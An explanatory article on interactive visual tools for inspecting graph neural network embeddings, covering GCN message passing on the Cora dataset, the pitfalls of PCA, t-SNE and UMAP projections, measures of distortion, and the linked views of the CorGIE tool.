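# Interactive visual tools for understanding what a graph model has learned

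## Graph models, their embeddings and the case for looking

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. A social network is a graph of people, and a molecule is a graph of atoms joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. The resulting vector is the node's embedding. Developers use the embeddings to predict, for instance, the topic of a scientific paper or the toxicity of a compound.

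Interactive visual tools show a graph model's embeddings beside the graph and its data. An analyst can select a group of nodes, see what they have in common, and look for cases that the model handles badly. The tools' developers argue that this kind of inspection reveals faults that don't show up in test scores. That may well be true, but it needs evidence of what analysts achieve with the tools.

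### The Cora citation network

Many of the examples in this field use Cora, a small dataset that *A Binary Classification Social Network Dataset for Graph Machine Learning* (2025) describes as the most used in graph machine learning research. Its nodes are 2,708 scientific papers on machine learning, and its edges are the citations between them. Each paper's features are a row of 1,433 zeros and ones. Each position in the row stands for a word in a fixed dictionary and holds a one if the paper contains that word. NetSet, a collection of graph datasets, lists 49,216 ones across all the papers, so the average paper has about 18 ones and more than 1,400 zeros.

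Finally, each paper has a label, its topic. *TAGLAS* (2024), another dataset collection, lists the seven topics as theory, reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, case-based reasoning and rule learning. (It also gives 10,556 edges where NetSet gives 5,429. Software often stores a link once in each direction, which would explain most of the difference.)

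The usual task is to predict each paper's topic. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora, which they took from *Collective Classification in Network Data* by Sen, Namata and colleagues (2008). They gave their model every paper's words and every citation, but the topics of only 140 papers, 20 per topic. The model classified 81.5% of 1,000 test papers correctly. An ordinary neural network that used only the words got 55.1%. Label propagation, an older method that spreads the known topics along the citations without using the words, got 68.0%. The citations therefore carry a great deal of information about topic, and combining them with the words improves accuracy.

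The labels may also be unreliable. A paper can belong to more than one topic, and *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which many nodes in the common citation datasets appeared to be mislabeled.

### Message passing, step by step

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is among the simplest GNNs. It consists of layers, and each layer updates all the nodes at once. For a node $i$ the update is

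$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after $l$ layers, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the node's features. The sum runs over node $i$ and its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$, and $d_i$ is the number of terms in that sum. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that is learned in training and shared by all nodes. $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

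To compute a node's new vector, each layer takes the vectors of the node and its neighbours, scales each one down according to how many neighbours the two nodes involved have, and adds them up. It then multiplies the sum by the weights and sets any negative values to zero. Without the scaling, a paper with hundreds of citations would get a very large vector, and the problem would get worse with each layer.

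For example, suppose four papers form a chain, B–A–C–D, where each dash is a citation, and the dictionary has two words, "reward" and "mutation". Papers A and B contain only "reward", so their features are (1, 0). Papers C and D contain only "mutation", so theirs are (0, 1). Each paper's sum includes the paper itself and its neighbors, so A and C have three terms each, while B and D have two.

To update A, give its own vector the weight 1/√(3·3) = 0.33, give C's the same, and give B's the weight 1/√(3·2) = 0.41. The weighted sum is (0.33 + 0.41, 0.33) = (0.74, 0.33). Now suppose that the weights $W$ keep the first number as it is and subtract it from the second. That gives (0.74, −0.41), and ReLU turns it into (0.74, 0). The same steps for all four papers give:

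| Paper | Features | Weighted sum | After one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.74, 0.33) | (0.74, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0.91, 0) | (0.91, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0.33, 0.74) | (0.33, 0.41) |
| D | (0, 1) | (0, 0.91) | (0, 0.91) |

C and D started out identical but now differ, because C has a neighbour that writes about rewards and D does not. A's new vector contains nothing from D, which is two steps away. But in a second layer A would take in C's new vector, which already has D's word mixed in. After $k$ layers, a node's embedding depends on its k-hop neighbours, the nodes that can be reached in at most $k$ steps along edges.

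The model that Kipf and Welling ran on Cora has two layers. The first turns the 1,433 zeros and ones into 16 numbers, and the second turns those 16 into seven scores, one per topic. They got their best results on citation networks with two or three layers. Training became difficult with more than seven layers unless they added shortcuts between layers.

Other GNNs are variations on a general scheme, which *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes as having three replaceable parts: a function that computes a message from each neighbour, an operation such as a sum that pools the messages regardless of their order, and a function that combines the result with the node's own vector. Graph attention networks, for example, learn how much weight to give each neighbour, whereas the GCN uses fixed weights based on neighbour counts. The term "message passing" covers all of these methods.

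### What an embedding is for, and why its numbers are hard to read

Embeddings serve three main kinds of prediction. In node classification, the model predicts a node's label, such as a paper's topic, from its embedding. In link prediction, it compares the embeddings of two nodes to predict whether an edge should join them, which is how a GNN can recommend a film to a viewer. Graph classification assigns a label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. This requires a single vector for the graph, which the model can get by summing or averaging the node embeddings, as *LatentFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains for chemistry.

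Each layer's embeddings lie in their own latent space, which has one dimension for each number in the vector. In the Cora model above, the hidden layer's latent space has 16 dimensions and contains 2,708 points.

It would be convenient if each dimension stood for something: number 5 for "about genetics", say. Usually it doesn't. In an ordinary dataset a column has a meaning, like a person's age or the activity of a gene, but Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Projector*, point out that the axes of an embedding typically have none. There is a simple reason. Suppose that the model's last step multiplies each embedding by a table of weights. Rotate all the embeddings together, and rotate the table the opposite way to compensate. Every prediction stays exactly the same, yet nearly every number in every embedding is now different. Nothing in the training objective favours one version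 over the other. (A function like ReLU right after the embedding removes some of this freedom, but the dimensions can still swap places without any effect on the predictions.)

Rotation changes the individual numbers in a vector, such as the 0.74 that comes first in A's, but it does not change the distances and angles between vectors, so analysts work with those. One measure of angle is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the new vectors of the four papers, it is 1 between A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0 between A and D.

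The final output of a classifier is an exception, because each number in it may correspond to one class. *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses such an embedding for Cora, whose seven numbers are the probabilities of the seven topics.

### Linked views, brushing and where the tools came from

This way of working is called visual analytics. Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Analytics*, define it as combining automated analysis with interactive visualization for understanding, reasoning and making decisions about very large and complex data. The computer does the clustering and arithmetic, and a person directs the analysis. It has become a popular way to study machine learning. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reviews 143 such papers from 2016 to 2022.

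Linked views are displays of the same data in which selecting items in one highlights them in all the others. For Cora, these might be a two-dimensional picture of the latent space, a drawing of the citation network and a chart of the most common words.

Brushing means selecting a group of items by dragging over them. When an analyst brushes a clump of points in the latent-space plot, the tool highlights the same papers in the citation network. The analyst can see within seconds whether those papers cite one another or share words, and then try another clump.

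Neither idea is new. Ward's *Creating and Manipulating N-Dimensional Brushes* traces interactive selection to PRIM-9, a system that Fisherkeller, Friedman and Tukey built in the 1970s. In *Brushing Scatterplots*, Becker and Cleveland (1987) developed the method for a grid of scatterplots, one for each pair of variables. The analyst moved a rectangle over one plot with a mouse, and the points under it changed in every plot at once.

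The Embedding Projector brought this style of work to machine-learning embeddings in 2016. Smilkov and colleagues had interviewed engineers and researchers at Google, who wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours, find large clusters and discover meaningful directions. The resulting web application let users rotate and zoom a cloud of points, click on a point to list its nearest neighbours, or isolate a group and reproject it. Newer general viewers handle far more data. *WizMap* (2023) summarises large embeddings at several levels of zoom, and *Embedding Atlas* (2025) draws millions of points in real time with linked charts of their metadata.

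A general viewer treats its data as a table of labeled vectors. For a GNN, this leaves out the edges, which are half of the input and, on Cora, the more informative half. Tools built for graphs also show the edges. The first was EmbeddingVis in 2018, followed by GNNLens in 2020, which focuses on wrong predictions, and CorGIE in 2021, which matches regions of the latent space with regions of the graph.

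Recent work focuses more on particular sciences, although *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025) is a general framework for examining GNN predictions. LatentFlow follows groups of molecules from layer to layer, and GNN-VIEW, from October 2026, is for people who build weather and ocean models. Other tools are for teaching. In *GNN 101*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) animate the update formula so that students can watch the numbers move through it. They separate teaching from debugging because beginners and developers need different things on the screen.

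### Does looking find anything?

The case for interactive visual tools usually begins with how little a single score shows. An accuracy of 81.5% on 1,000 papers means about 185 mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they are scattered evenly or concentrated in one part of the network, or what caused them. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of error measures for weather models, which show how much and where a forecast fails but not why.

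This is true, but a developer can find out which topics fail without a display, by counting the errors per topic. The same method works for any trait that already has a column in the data or that a short script can compute. A display becomes useful when the failing group has no name yet. Counting errors also relies on the labels being correct, whereas a person who reads a few of the 185 papers may decide that the model was right and the label wrong.

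GNNExplainer, a 2019 method, explains one prediction at a time by picking out the small part of the graph that matters most for it. Jin and colleagues object that such explanations make it hard to see what a whole set of errors has in common. One of the GNN experts they worked with had noticed that misclassified nodes tend to lie far from any labelled node. This pattern shows only across many nodes, because in a single explanation the distance would look like an accident. Once someone suspects the pattern, though, a program can quickly test it on the entire graph.

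The important step, then, is coming up with a suspicion to test. Keim and colleagues hold that fully automated analysis works reliably only for well-defined problems, and they count discovering the unexpected among the goals of visual analytics. Probes, for example, are small classifiers that test whether frozen embeddings encode a given property, so a researcher must choose the property first. An analyst who browses may notice a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

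GNN-VIEW is a recent example of why it helps to look at a model's graph. Lucatelli and colleagues examined the graph of Njord, an ocean forecasting model, in which edges carry information from points on the sea surface to a coarser mesh and between the nodes of that mesh. On the map, they found points in the Kara Sea with no connection to the mesh, an edge that ran straight across Wales, and a Baltic Sea cut off from the rest of the ocean. A developer can fix these faults in the graph before training the model.

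These problems may not have surprised Njord's developers, who knew that such things happen and already capped edge length and ran a repair step for isolated points. The tool found the Kara Sea points by searching for nodes with no outgoing edges, which takes one line of code. The map was more useful for the edge across Wales. A cutoff of 250 km isolated that edge, but a cutoff of 200 km also caught legitimate long links, and someone had to look at the coastline to tell them apart. A program with a map of the land could do that too. The example comes from the tool's own developers, who say that user studies would be a valuable next step.

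A fair test would therefore compare how many real faults an analyst finds with the tool and how many another finds with only scripts and static plots. It would also count false alarms, because people are very good at seeing patterns. Kipf and Welling ran an untrained GCN, with random weights, on a well-known network of 34 members of a karate club. Its embeddings were comparable to those of DeepWalk, which does need training. This happens because each layer mixes a node's vector with those of its neighbours, so nodes that share many neighbours tend to end up close together almost regardless of the weights. An analyst who sees tidy groups in a latent space therefore cannot conclude from them alone that training contributed to them.

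## Projecting an embedding and checking the picture

The latent space in the hidden layer of the Cora model has 16 dimensions, so a visual tool first computes a projection, a two-dimensional picture in which each node is a point. The projection loses information, and a clear group in the picture may come from training, from message passing, or only from the projection method. It makes sense to rule out the projection method first.

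Most tools project the embedding with principal component analysis (PCA), t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), or uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP). CorGIE uses UMAP.

### PCA

PCA finds the direction in latent space along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The picture shows each node's position along the first two directions. The main setting for the user to choose is whether to rescale the columns beforehand.

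A PCA picture can't show two points farther apart than they are in the original embedding, so a gap between two groups in the picture is a real gap. Groups that overlap in the picture may still be separate in the embedding, along a direction the picture doesn't show.

PCA also gives the share of the total variance that the picture captures, which varies widely between datasets. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), the first two directions captured 49.1% of the variance for 23,822 mouse brain cells, but 5.8% for 3,450 human genotypes. Some populations that overlapped in the genotype picture were separated along the third direction.

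### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE gives up on most distances and concentrates on neighbours. For each point $i$, it converts the distances to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Near points get large shares and distant points get almost nothing. The program sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, and a common default is 30. The program then averages the shares in both directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points.

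Next it computes a similar quantity $q_{ij}$ from the positions $y_i$ in the picture, proportional to $1/(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)$. It starts from an initial layout and moves the points to reduce the mismatch $\sum p_{ij} \log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

This explains two common misreadings. If two points are far apart in latent space, $p_{ij}$ is close to zero, and so is their term in the sum. They must stay apart in the picture, but how far apart hardly matters. Each point also gets its own width, so a point in a sparse region has as many effective neighbours as one in a dense region, and loose and dense groups can look equally dense.

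UMAP starts by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It then lets linked points attract each other while all points repel each other. The user sets the number of neighbours and a minimum distance, which controls how tightly points can pack. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP's attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, which makes its clusters more compact. Both methods stop at a layout that small moves can't improve, and a different start can lead to a different layout. (Tools that follow a model over training therefore have to keep the layouts consistent.)

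De Bodt and colleagues measured the trade-off on four datasets. They counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest in the picture, and correlated the original distances with those in the picture.

| Dataset | Neighbours kept: PCA | t-SNE | UMAP | Distance correlation: PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 2% | 46% | 25% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
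| Brain organoid cells | 2% | 38% | 21% | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Human genotypes | 4% | 20% | 14% | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0% | 26% | 8% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

t-SNE is the best of the three at keeping neighbours on every dataset, and it still loses more than half of them. None of these datasets is a GNN embedding, and all have at least 50 dimensions. A 16-dimensional layer should be easier to flatten, but an analyst who clicks on a node and looks at the dots around it shouldn't assume that those are the model's nearest nodes. The tool can list the true neighbours from the embedding itself.

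### Reading clusters, sizes and gaps

| In the picture | PCA | t-SNE or UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Several nodes form a clump | They may differ along directions that the picture omits | They are usually neighbours, though perhaps part of a continuum |
| One clump is larger than another | It is more spread out along the plotted directions | Its area says little about its spread |
| There is a gap between two clumps | The gap is real | The method may have exaggerated or created it |
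| Two clumps are far apart | The true distance is at least as large | The distance has little meaning |

Gaps between clusters can mislead. The organoid cells came from lab-grown brain tissue of different ages, and the main pattern in the data is a continuous path of development, but UMAP and especially t-SNE broke it up into clusters. In the genotype data, a child with parents from different continents may land inside one cluster rather than between two. Similarly, a Cora paper that belongs to two topics could look like a clear member of one, though it may be the sort of case the analyst is looking for.

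*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that there is no limit to how much t-SNE can exaggerate clusters. The reason lies in the formula for $p_{j|i}$. Suppose that a point has just two others around it, at squared distances 1 and 3, and that $\sigma_i = 1$. Their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 100 to both squared distances multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the shares don't change. But the distances have gone from 1 and 1.73, which are very different, to 10.05 and 10.15, which are almost equal.

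The same method works on a whole dataset. Bergam and colleagues took a dataset of 2,638 blood cells and built an impostor whose clusters were much more weakly separated, but whose t-SNE picture was practically indistinguishable from the original. The order of each point's neighbours was the same in both datasets. The picture therefore showed the neighbours correctly but contained no information about how strongly the clusters were separated.

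A projection can also hide real clusters. In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added one point at the average of the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most of them, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, though PCA still showed them. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several such points could change its clusters considerably.

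These examples rely on the fact that distances between points tend to be similar in high-dimensional data. Thousands of points can't be nearly equidistant in 16 dimensions, so the small Cora model is fairly safe from the extreme versions, but GNNs with hundreds of numbers per node are more vulnerable.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

A projection can make two kinds of error with neighbours. It can place nodes side by side that aren't close in latent space (false neighbours), or separate nodes that are (missing neighbours). The standard measures of the two come from Venna and Kaski (2001), in *Neighborhood Preservation in Nonlinear Projection Methods*. Trustworthiness is

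$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \big(r(i,j) - k\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of points and $k$ is the number of neighbours to check, which must be less than half of $N$. The set $U_k(i)$ contains the false neighbours of point $i$, which are among its $k$ nearest points in the picture but not in the original space. The rank $r(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the nearest point to $i$ in the original space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. The penalty for a false neighbour $j$ grows with $r(i,j)$.

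Continuity swaps the two spaces:

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in V_k(i)} \big(\hat{r}(i,j) - k\big)$$

$V_k(i)$ contains the neighbours missing from the picture, and $\hat{r}(i,j)$ is the rank in the picture. Trustworthiness falls when two separate groups overlap, and continuity falls when one group splits in two. A nonlinear projection has to compromise between trustworthiness and continuity, as Venna and Kaski point out in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*.

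For six points and $k = 1$, the fraction in front of the sum is 2/(6 × 1 × 8) = 2/48. If five points have the right nearest neighbour in the picture, but the sixth point's nearest neighbour there is its fourth nearest in the embedding, the penalty is 4 − 1 = 3 and trustworthiness is 1 − (2/48) × 3 = 0.875. If the sixth point's nearest neighbour in the embedding is its second nearest in the picture, the continuity penalty is 2 − 1 = 1 and continuity is 1 − 2/48 ≈ 0.958.

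These scores can make a picture look better than it is. The worst possible picture gets 0, but with $k = 1$ a picture that scatters the points at random gets 0.5 on average, and about the same holds for any $k$ that is small compared with $N$. Scores can also be high on a large dataset when every neighbour is wrong. If all ten of each paper's neighbours in a picture of Cora's 2,708 papers were false, and each was really about its 100th nearest, trustworthiness with $k = 10$ would still be 1 − 2 × 90/5,385, or about 0.97. Such a picture might be fine for finding broad groups but useless for looking up similar papers, so it helps to report the share of neighbours kept as well.

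Neither measure covers relations between whole clusters, so Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2021) proposed two that do, Steadiness and Cohesiveness. Steadiness measures to what extent clusters in the picture are also clusters in the original space, and Cohesiveness measures the reverse.

### How often analysts misuse projections

Many analysts use t-SNE and UMAP for tasks they don't suit. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that project high-dimensional data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The researchers sorted the analysts' purposes into seven tasks and rated t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. For judging the distance between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how well labelled classes separate, they recommended PCA or multidimensional scaling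 (MDS), which preserves all the pairwise distances as closely as possible.

Jeon and colleagues counted a paper as misusing a method if the method didn't suit the task. Misuse was much more common on the four distance and density tasks. t-SNE had the most misuses and UMAP the highest rate of misuse, but about half of the uses of PCA and MDS were also misuses. Forty-four percent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern held among papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019) had warned against such misuse.

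These figures cover choices of method, and the review didn't establish how many of the papers reached false conclusions. Almost none of the papers reported their settings, so the projections were assessed only by which method was used. The review also left out papers about network data, so the rate for graph tools is unknown. Misuse is still a concern, because people often project a classifier's embeddings to see whether the model has separated the classes, and t-SNE and UMAP are unsuitable for that task according to the review.

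Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 practitioners. Eight had tuned the settings by hand until the picture was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups, and four did so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything else. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Habits differ between fields. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple linear projections like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP.

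Outliers matter here because problem cases are often unusual nodes, but the sources disagree about whether t-SNE is good for finding them. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as the better methods for this, citing a user study in which people did best with these two. Bergam and colleagues consider t-SNE unsuitable. They proved that a t-SNE picture of a large dataset cannot place one point farther from the others than about 3.3 times the others' width, however remote the point really is, and in practice the distance is usually far smaller. When they projected 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in.

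Both results can be right, because a t-SNE picture may show that a point belongs to no cluster without showing how remote it is, and a small group of remote points can look like any other small cluster. An easier way to find remote nodes for a GNN, which needs no picture, is to sort all nodes by the distance to their nearest neighbours in latent space.

De Bodt and colleagues, who didn't count misuses, view projections more favorably. They compare the methods to microscopes, which reveal things nobody was looking for. Their own pictures have exposed clusters of retracted papers, for example. They advise looking at several methods and settings, never running further calculations such as clustering on the two-dimensional positions, and separately testing any hypothesis a picture suggests. Jeon and colleagues propose a more specific order of work: identify the task, choose a method and a distortion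 measure that fit it, tune the settings by that measure instead of by eye, and then mark the badly projected points. The two sets of advice are compatible, and neither group tells analysts to give up t-SNE or UMAP.

### Choosing among many views

In *Visualizing High-Dimensional Graph Embeddings via Informed Multi-View Projections*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) offer many pictures of a graph instead of perfecting one. They place the graph's nodes in ten dimensions and then search for good two-dimensional views. Their tool, DataFly, lets the user fly from one view to the next. The vectors come from graph-drawing algorithms, not trained GNNs, but the same search would work on GNN embeddings.

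One of their examples is a football network with 115 nodes and 613 edges. The members of a class form an obvious cluster when the embedding is plotted along some pairs of axes but not others, even though the embedding itself is unchanged.

Like PCA, DataFly produces linear views, multiplying each node's ten numbers by a 10-by-2 table of weights to get its position on the screen. The search starts from the PCA view and adjusts the 20 weights step by step to improve a chosen score, such as the number of edge crossings. On 14 test graphs, Ji and colleagues compared the best views with drawings that the same algorithm, neato, made directly in two dimensions. The views had 23.3% fewer edge crossings, 16.9% less variation in edge length, and a 12.8% better score for the angles between edges. They were 12.2% worse on stress, which measures how badly the distances on the screen match the number of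 steps between nodes in the graph. Each figure comes from a view optimized for that score, so no single view had all the gains. With a second drawing algorithm, sfdp, the reduction in crossings was only 6.8% and not statistically significant.

Most of these scores measure how easy a drawing is to read, which is useful but differs from accuracy. Ji and colleagues also ran a usability study with four people, who liked rotating the view and said it revealed hidden connections. The study didn't measure whether the participants' conclusions were correct.

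The football example is probably the most useful part for GNNs. A 16-dimensional layer has 120 pairs of principal components, so a tool that shows only the first pair may hide a class that the model separates well. If a class does not stand out in that default view, this is only weak evidence that the model has failed to learn it. If a straight line separates two groups in even one linear view, a flat boundary also separates them in the full latent space.

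But searching through views also makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. In ten dimensions, some view will separate almost any 11 nodes into any two groups the analyst chooses. A split of a few dozen nodes that appears in one view out of 120 deserves suspicion, but a split of 1,000 nodes is much less likely to occur by chance.

### A checking routine

If an analyst projects the Cora embeddings with UMAP and sees a clump of 200 papers, the easiest check is to make more pictures, for example with 5, 15 and 50 neighbours and three random seeds each, plus t-SNE at a few perplexities and PCA. The analyst can colour the 200 papers in each picture and see whether they stay together. The settings should vary as well as the seed, because many programs compute the starting layout from the data, and pictures that share a starting layout may agree for that reason alone. The analyst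 should keep all the pictures, not just the best-looking ones.

The next step is to measure the distortion. Trustworthiness, continuity and the share of neighbours kept each take a line or two of code to compute. An average over all nodes can hide a badly distorted region, so it is better to compute the errors per node and colour the picture by them. If the 200 papers have mostly false neighbours, the clump is not worth pursuing.

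The last check uses the original 16 numbers per paper instead of the picture. The analyst can compute the silhouette score, which Bergam and colleagues use to measure the strength of clusters. For each paper, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, it is 0.6, which suggests a distinct group. With $a = 4$ and $b = 5$, it is 0.2, and the picture probably exaggerates the gap. The analyst can also run a clustering algorithm on the 16-dimensional embeddings and see whether it finds roughly the same 200 papers.

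One way to check a clump is to generate 2,708 random points with the same averages and correlations as the embeddings and project them with the same settings. If equally tidy clumps appear, the original clump is weak evidence of a real cluster. This is not yet a standard procedure, and De Bodt and colleagues list finding better ways to confirm visible clusters among the field's open problems.

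## Selecting nodes and following them across linked views

If a clump of 200 papers passes these checks, the analyst knows that the model places them close together, but not why. The papers may cite one another, use the same words, or belong together for some less obvious reason. The analyst next selects the clump and looks at the same papers in other views.

CorGIE is a good example because Liu and colleagues built the whole tool around this step and described its algorithms in detail. The code is also public, and the University of Zurich, which took part in the project, reports that CorGIE earned a replicability stamp, an award for papers with a complete open-source implementation.

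### Specify, then correspond

CorGIE sorts the information about a graph and its model into three spaces. The latent space holds the embeddings, the topology space holds the nodes and edges of the input graph, and the feature space holds the data attached to each node, such as the words in a Cora paper.

The analyst repeats two steps, which Liu and colleagues call "specify" and "correspond". To specify, the analyst picks nodes in any of the spaces, such as a clump in the latent-space plot, the neighbours of one paper, or every paper that contains the word "mutation". The analyst can also pick nodes by the model's results, such as all the misclassified ones. To correspond, the analyst checks whether nodes that belong together in one space also belong together in the others. If the papers in a clump share many citations and many words, the analyst can see why the model grouped them. The answer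 often suggests a new selection to examine, perhaps half of the clump.

This scheme replaced a much more complicated one, which had separate tasks for cases such as outliers and single nodes. Liu and colleagues found that nearly every question could be answered by selecting one or two groups of nodes and checking them in the other views. They designed the tool for up to two groups because a third was rarely necessary.

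The analyst can hover over, select or focus on nodes. Hovering over a node highlights it in every view until the mouse moves away. Clicking on a node or brushing several selects them and keeps them highlighted. Focusing saves the selected nodes as a focal group for closer study and starts the slow calculations for a new drawing of the group's neighbourhood and new charts of its features and distances. Analysts typically use the actions in that order, which avoids waiting a minute for a drawing of nodes that turn out to be uninteresting.

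*InteractiveGNNExplainer* has a simpler design centred on a single node. When the user selects a node, the tool highlights it in the embedding plot and charts its features. The graph and the embedding plot use the same colours for the predicted classes.

Highlighting only follows a few nodes at a time. To follow all of them, CorGIE can colour each node by its position in the UMAP picture, so that nearby nodes get similar colours, and use the same colours in its drawings of the graph, though the colours inherit any errors in the UMAP picture. In a network of users and films, for example, Liu and colleagues noticed a patch of green users around the edge of the graph drawing who had all watched the same film and no others. The matching colours meant that the model had placed these users close together, and Liu and colleagues gave it credit for this. It deserves little credit, because almost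 any GNN, trained or not, gives nearly the same embedding to two users with the same single neighbour and similar features.

For the feature space, CorGIE draws a histogram of each feature if there are no more than about a dozen. Cora's 1,433 words are too many for histograms, so each word becomes a small square, which is darker if more papers contain the word. There is one block of squares for all papers, one for each focal group, and one for the difference between the two groups. The difference block subtracts counts, so it can be misleading when the groups differ in size. For example, if 10% of papers contain the word "network" in both a group of 400 and a group of 100, the counts are 40 and 10, and the square shows a difference of 30 even though the word is equally common in both groups.

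### A distance for each space

To compare thousands of pairs of nodes, CorGIE needs numbers, so it defines a distance between two nodes in each space. The latent distance is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$d_{\text{latent}}(i,j) = 1 - \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

The topological distance is the Jaccard distance. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of k-hop neighbours of node $i$, then

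$$d_{\text{topology}}(i,j) = 1 - \frac{|N_k(i) \cap N_k(j)|}{|N_k(i) \cup N_k(j)|}$$

To measure how far apart two nodes are by their neighbours, CorGIE divides the number of neighbours they share by the number that at least one of them has, then subtracts the result from 1. The distance is 0 if the nodes have exactly the same neighbours and 1 if they have none in common. For features, CorGIE uses Euclidean distance.

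Suppose one node has the neighbours {1, 2, 3, 4} and another has {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. They share four out of five neighbours, so their topological distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If their embeddings are the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0 and their latent distance is 1. The two nodes have almost the same neighbours, but the model puts them far apart, which is suspicious.

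The analyst would naturally check the feature distance next. If the two nodes have very different features, that difference may justify the model's separation of them. If the features are similar too, the analyst has to look at how the neighbours are arranged, because the Jaccard distance does not distinguish direct neighbours from those two steps away.

Euclidean distance also has a problem with data like Cora's. It can rate two papers with no words in common as closer than two that share many, just because the first two have fewer words. For rows of zeros and ones, the distance is the square root of the number of words that appear in only one of the two papers. Two papers with five words each and none in common are at distance √10 ≈ 3.2, while two papers with 18 words each that share ten of them are at distance √16 = 4.

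### Drawing the neighbourhood of a group

CorGIE has a drawing of the entire graph, but with thousands of nodes it can become a tangle. When the analyst focuses a group, the tool therefore draws only the surrounding part of the graph. It computes this k-hop layout as follows:

1. Sort the nodes into the focal group, its direct neighbours, the nodes two steps away, and so on up to at most three steps. Leave out everything else. In a small example by Liu and colleagues, the focal group is {d, f}, the direct neighbours are {b, e, g, k}, and {a, c, h, l} are two steps away. Each node appears only once, in the set nearest to the focal group.
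2. Put each set in a box and place the boxes from left to right, starting with the focal group. If there are two focal groups, one goes above the other.
3. Arrange the nodes inside each box with UMAP, using their topological distances, so that nodes with similar neighbours end up together. The user can choose whether these distances count all links within k hops or only links to the previous box.
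4. Try turning each box by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or flipping it horizontally or vertically, and keep the combination that makes the links between boxes easiest to read. With six options per box, four boxes have 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.
5. If the user wants, bundle edges that run close together.

The drawing mirrors the way a GNN passes messages, from the outer boxes to the focal nodes on the left. For a two-layer model, it shows every node that could have contributed to a focal node's embedding. Few edges cross, but the nodes in a box can overlap a lot. UMAP arranges the nodes inside each box, so a clump there needs the same checks as a clump in any other UMAP plot.

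Liu and colleagues timed the layout on a 2020 laptop, using two focal groups for each of three graphs. The largest graph was a co-authorship network of about 10,000 researchers.

| Graph | Nodes drawn | Nodes in the largest box | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1,088 | 370 | 4.7 s |
| Films | 1,088 | 633 | 5.5 s |
| Cora | 989 | 576 | 3.9 s |
| Cora | 2,116 | 1,028 | 9.6 s |
| Co-authors | 9,528 | 4,254 | 57.6 s |
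| Co-authors | 9,951 | 6,544 | 123.9 s |

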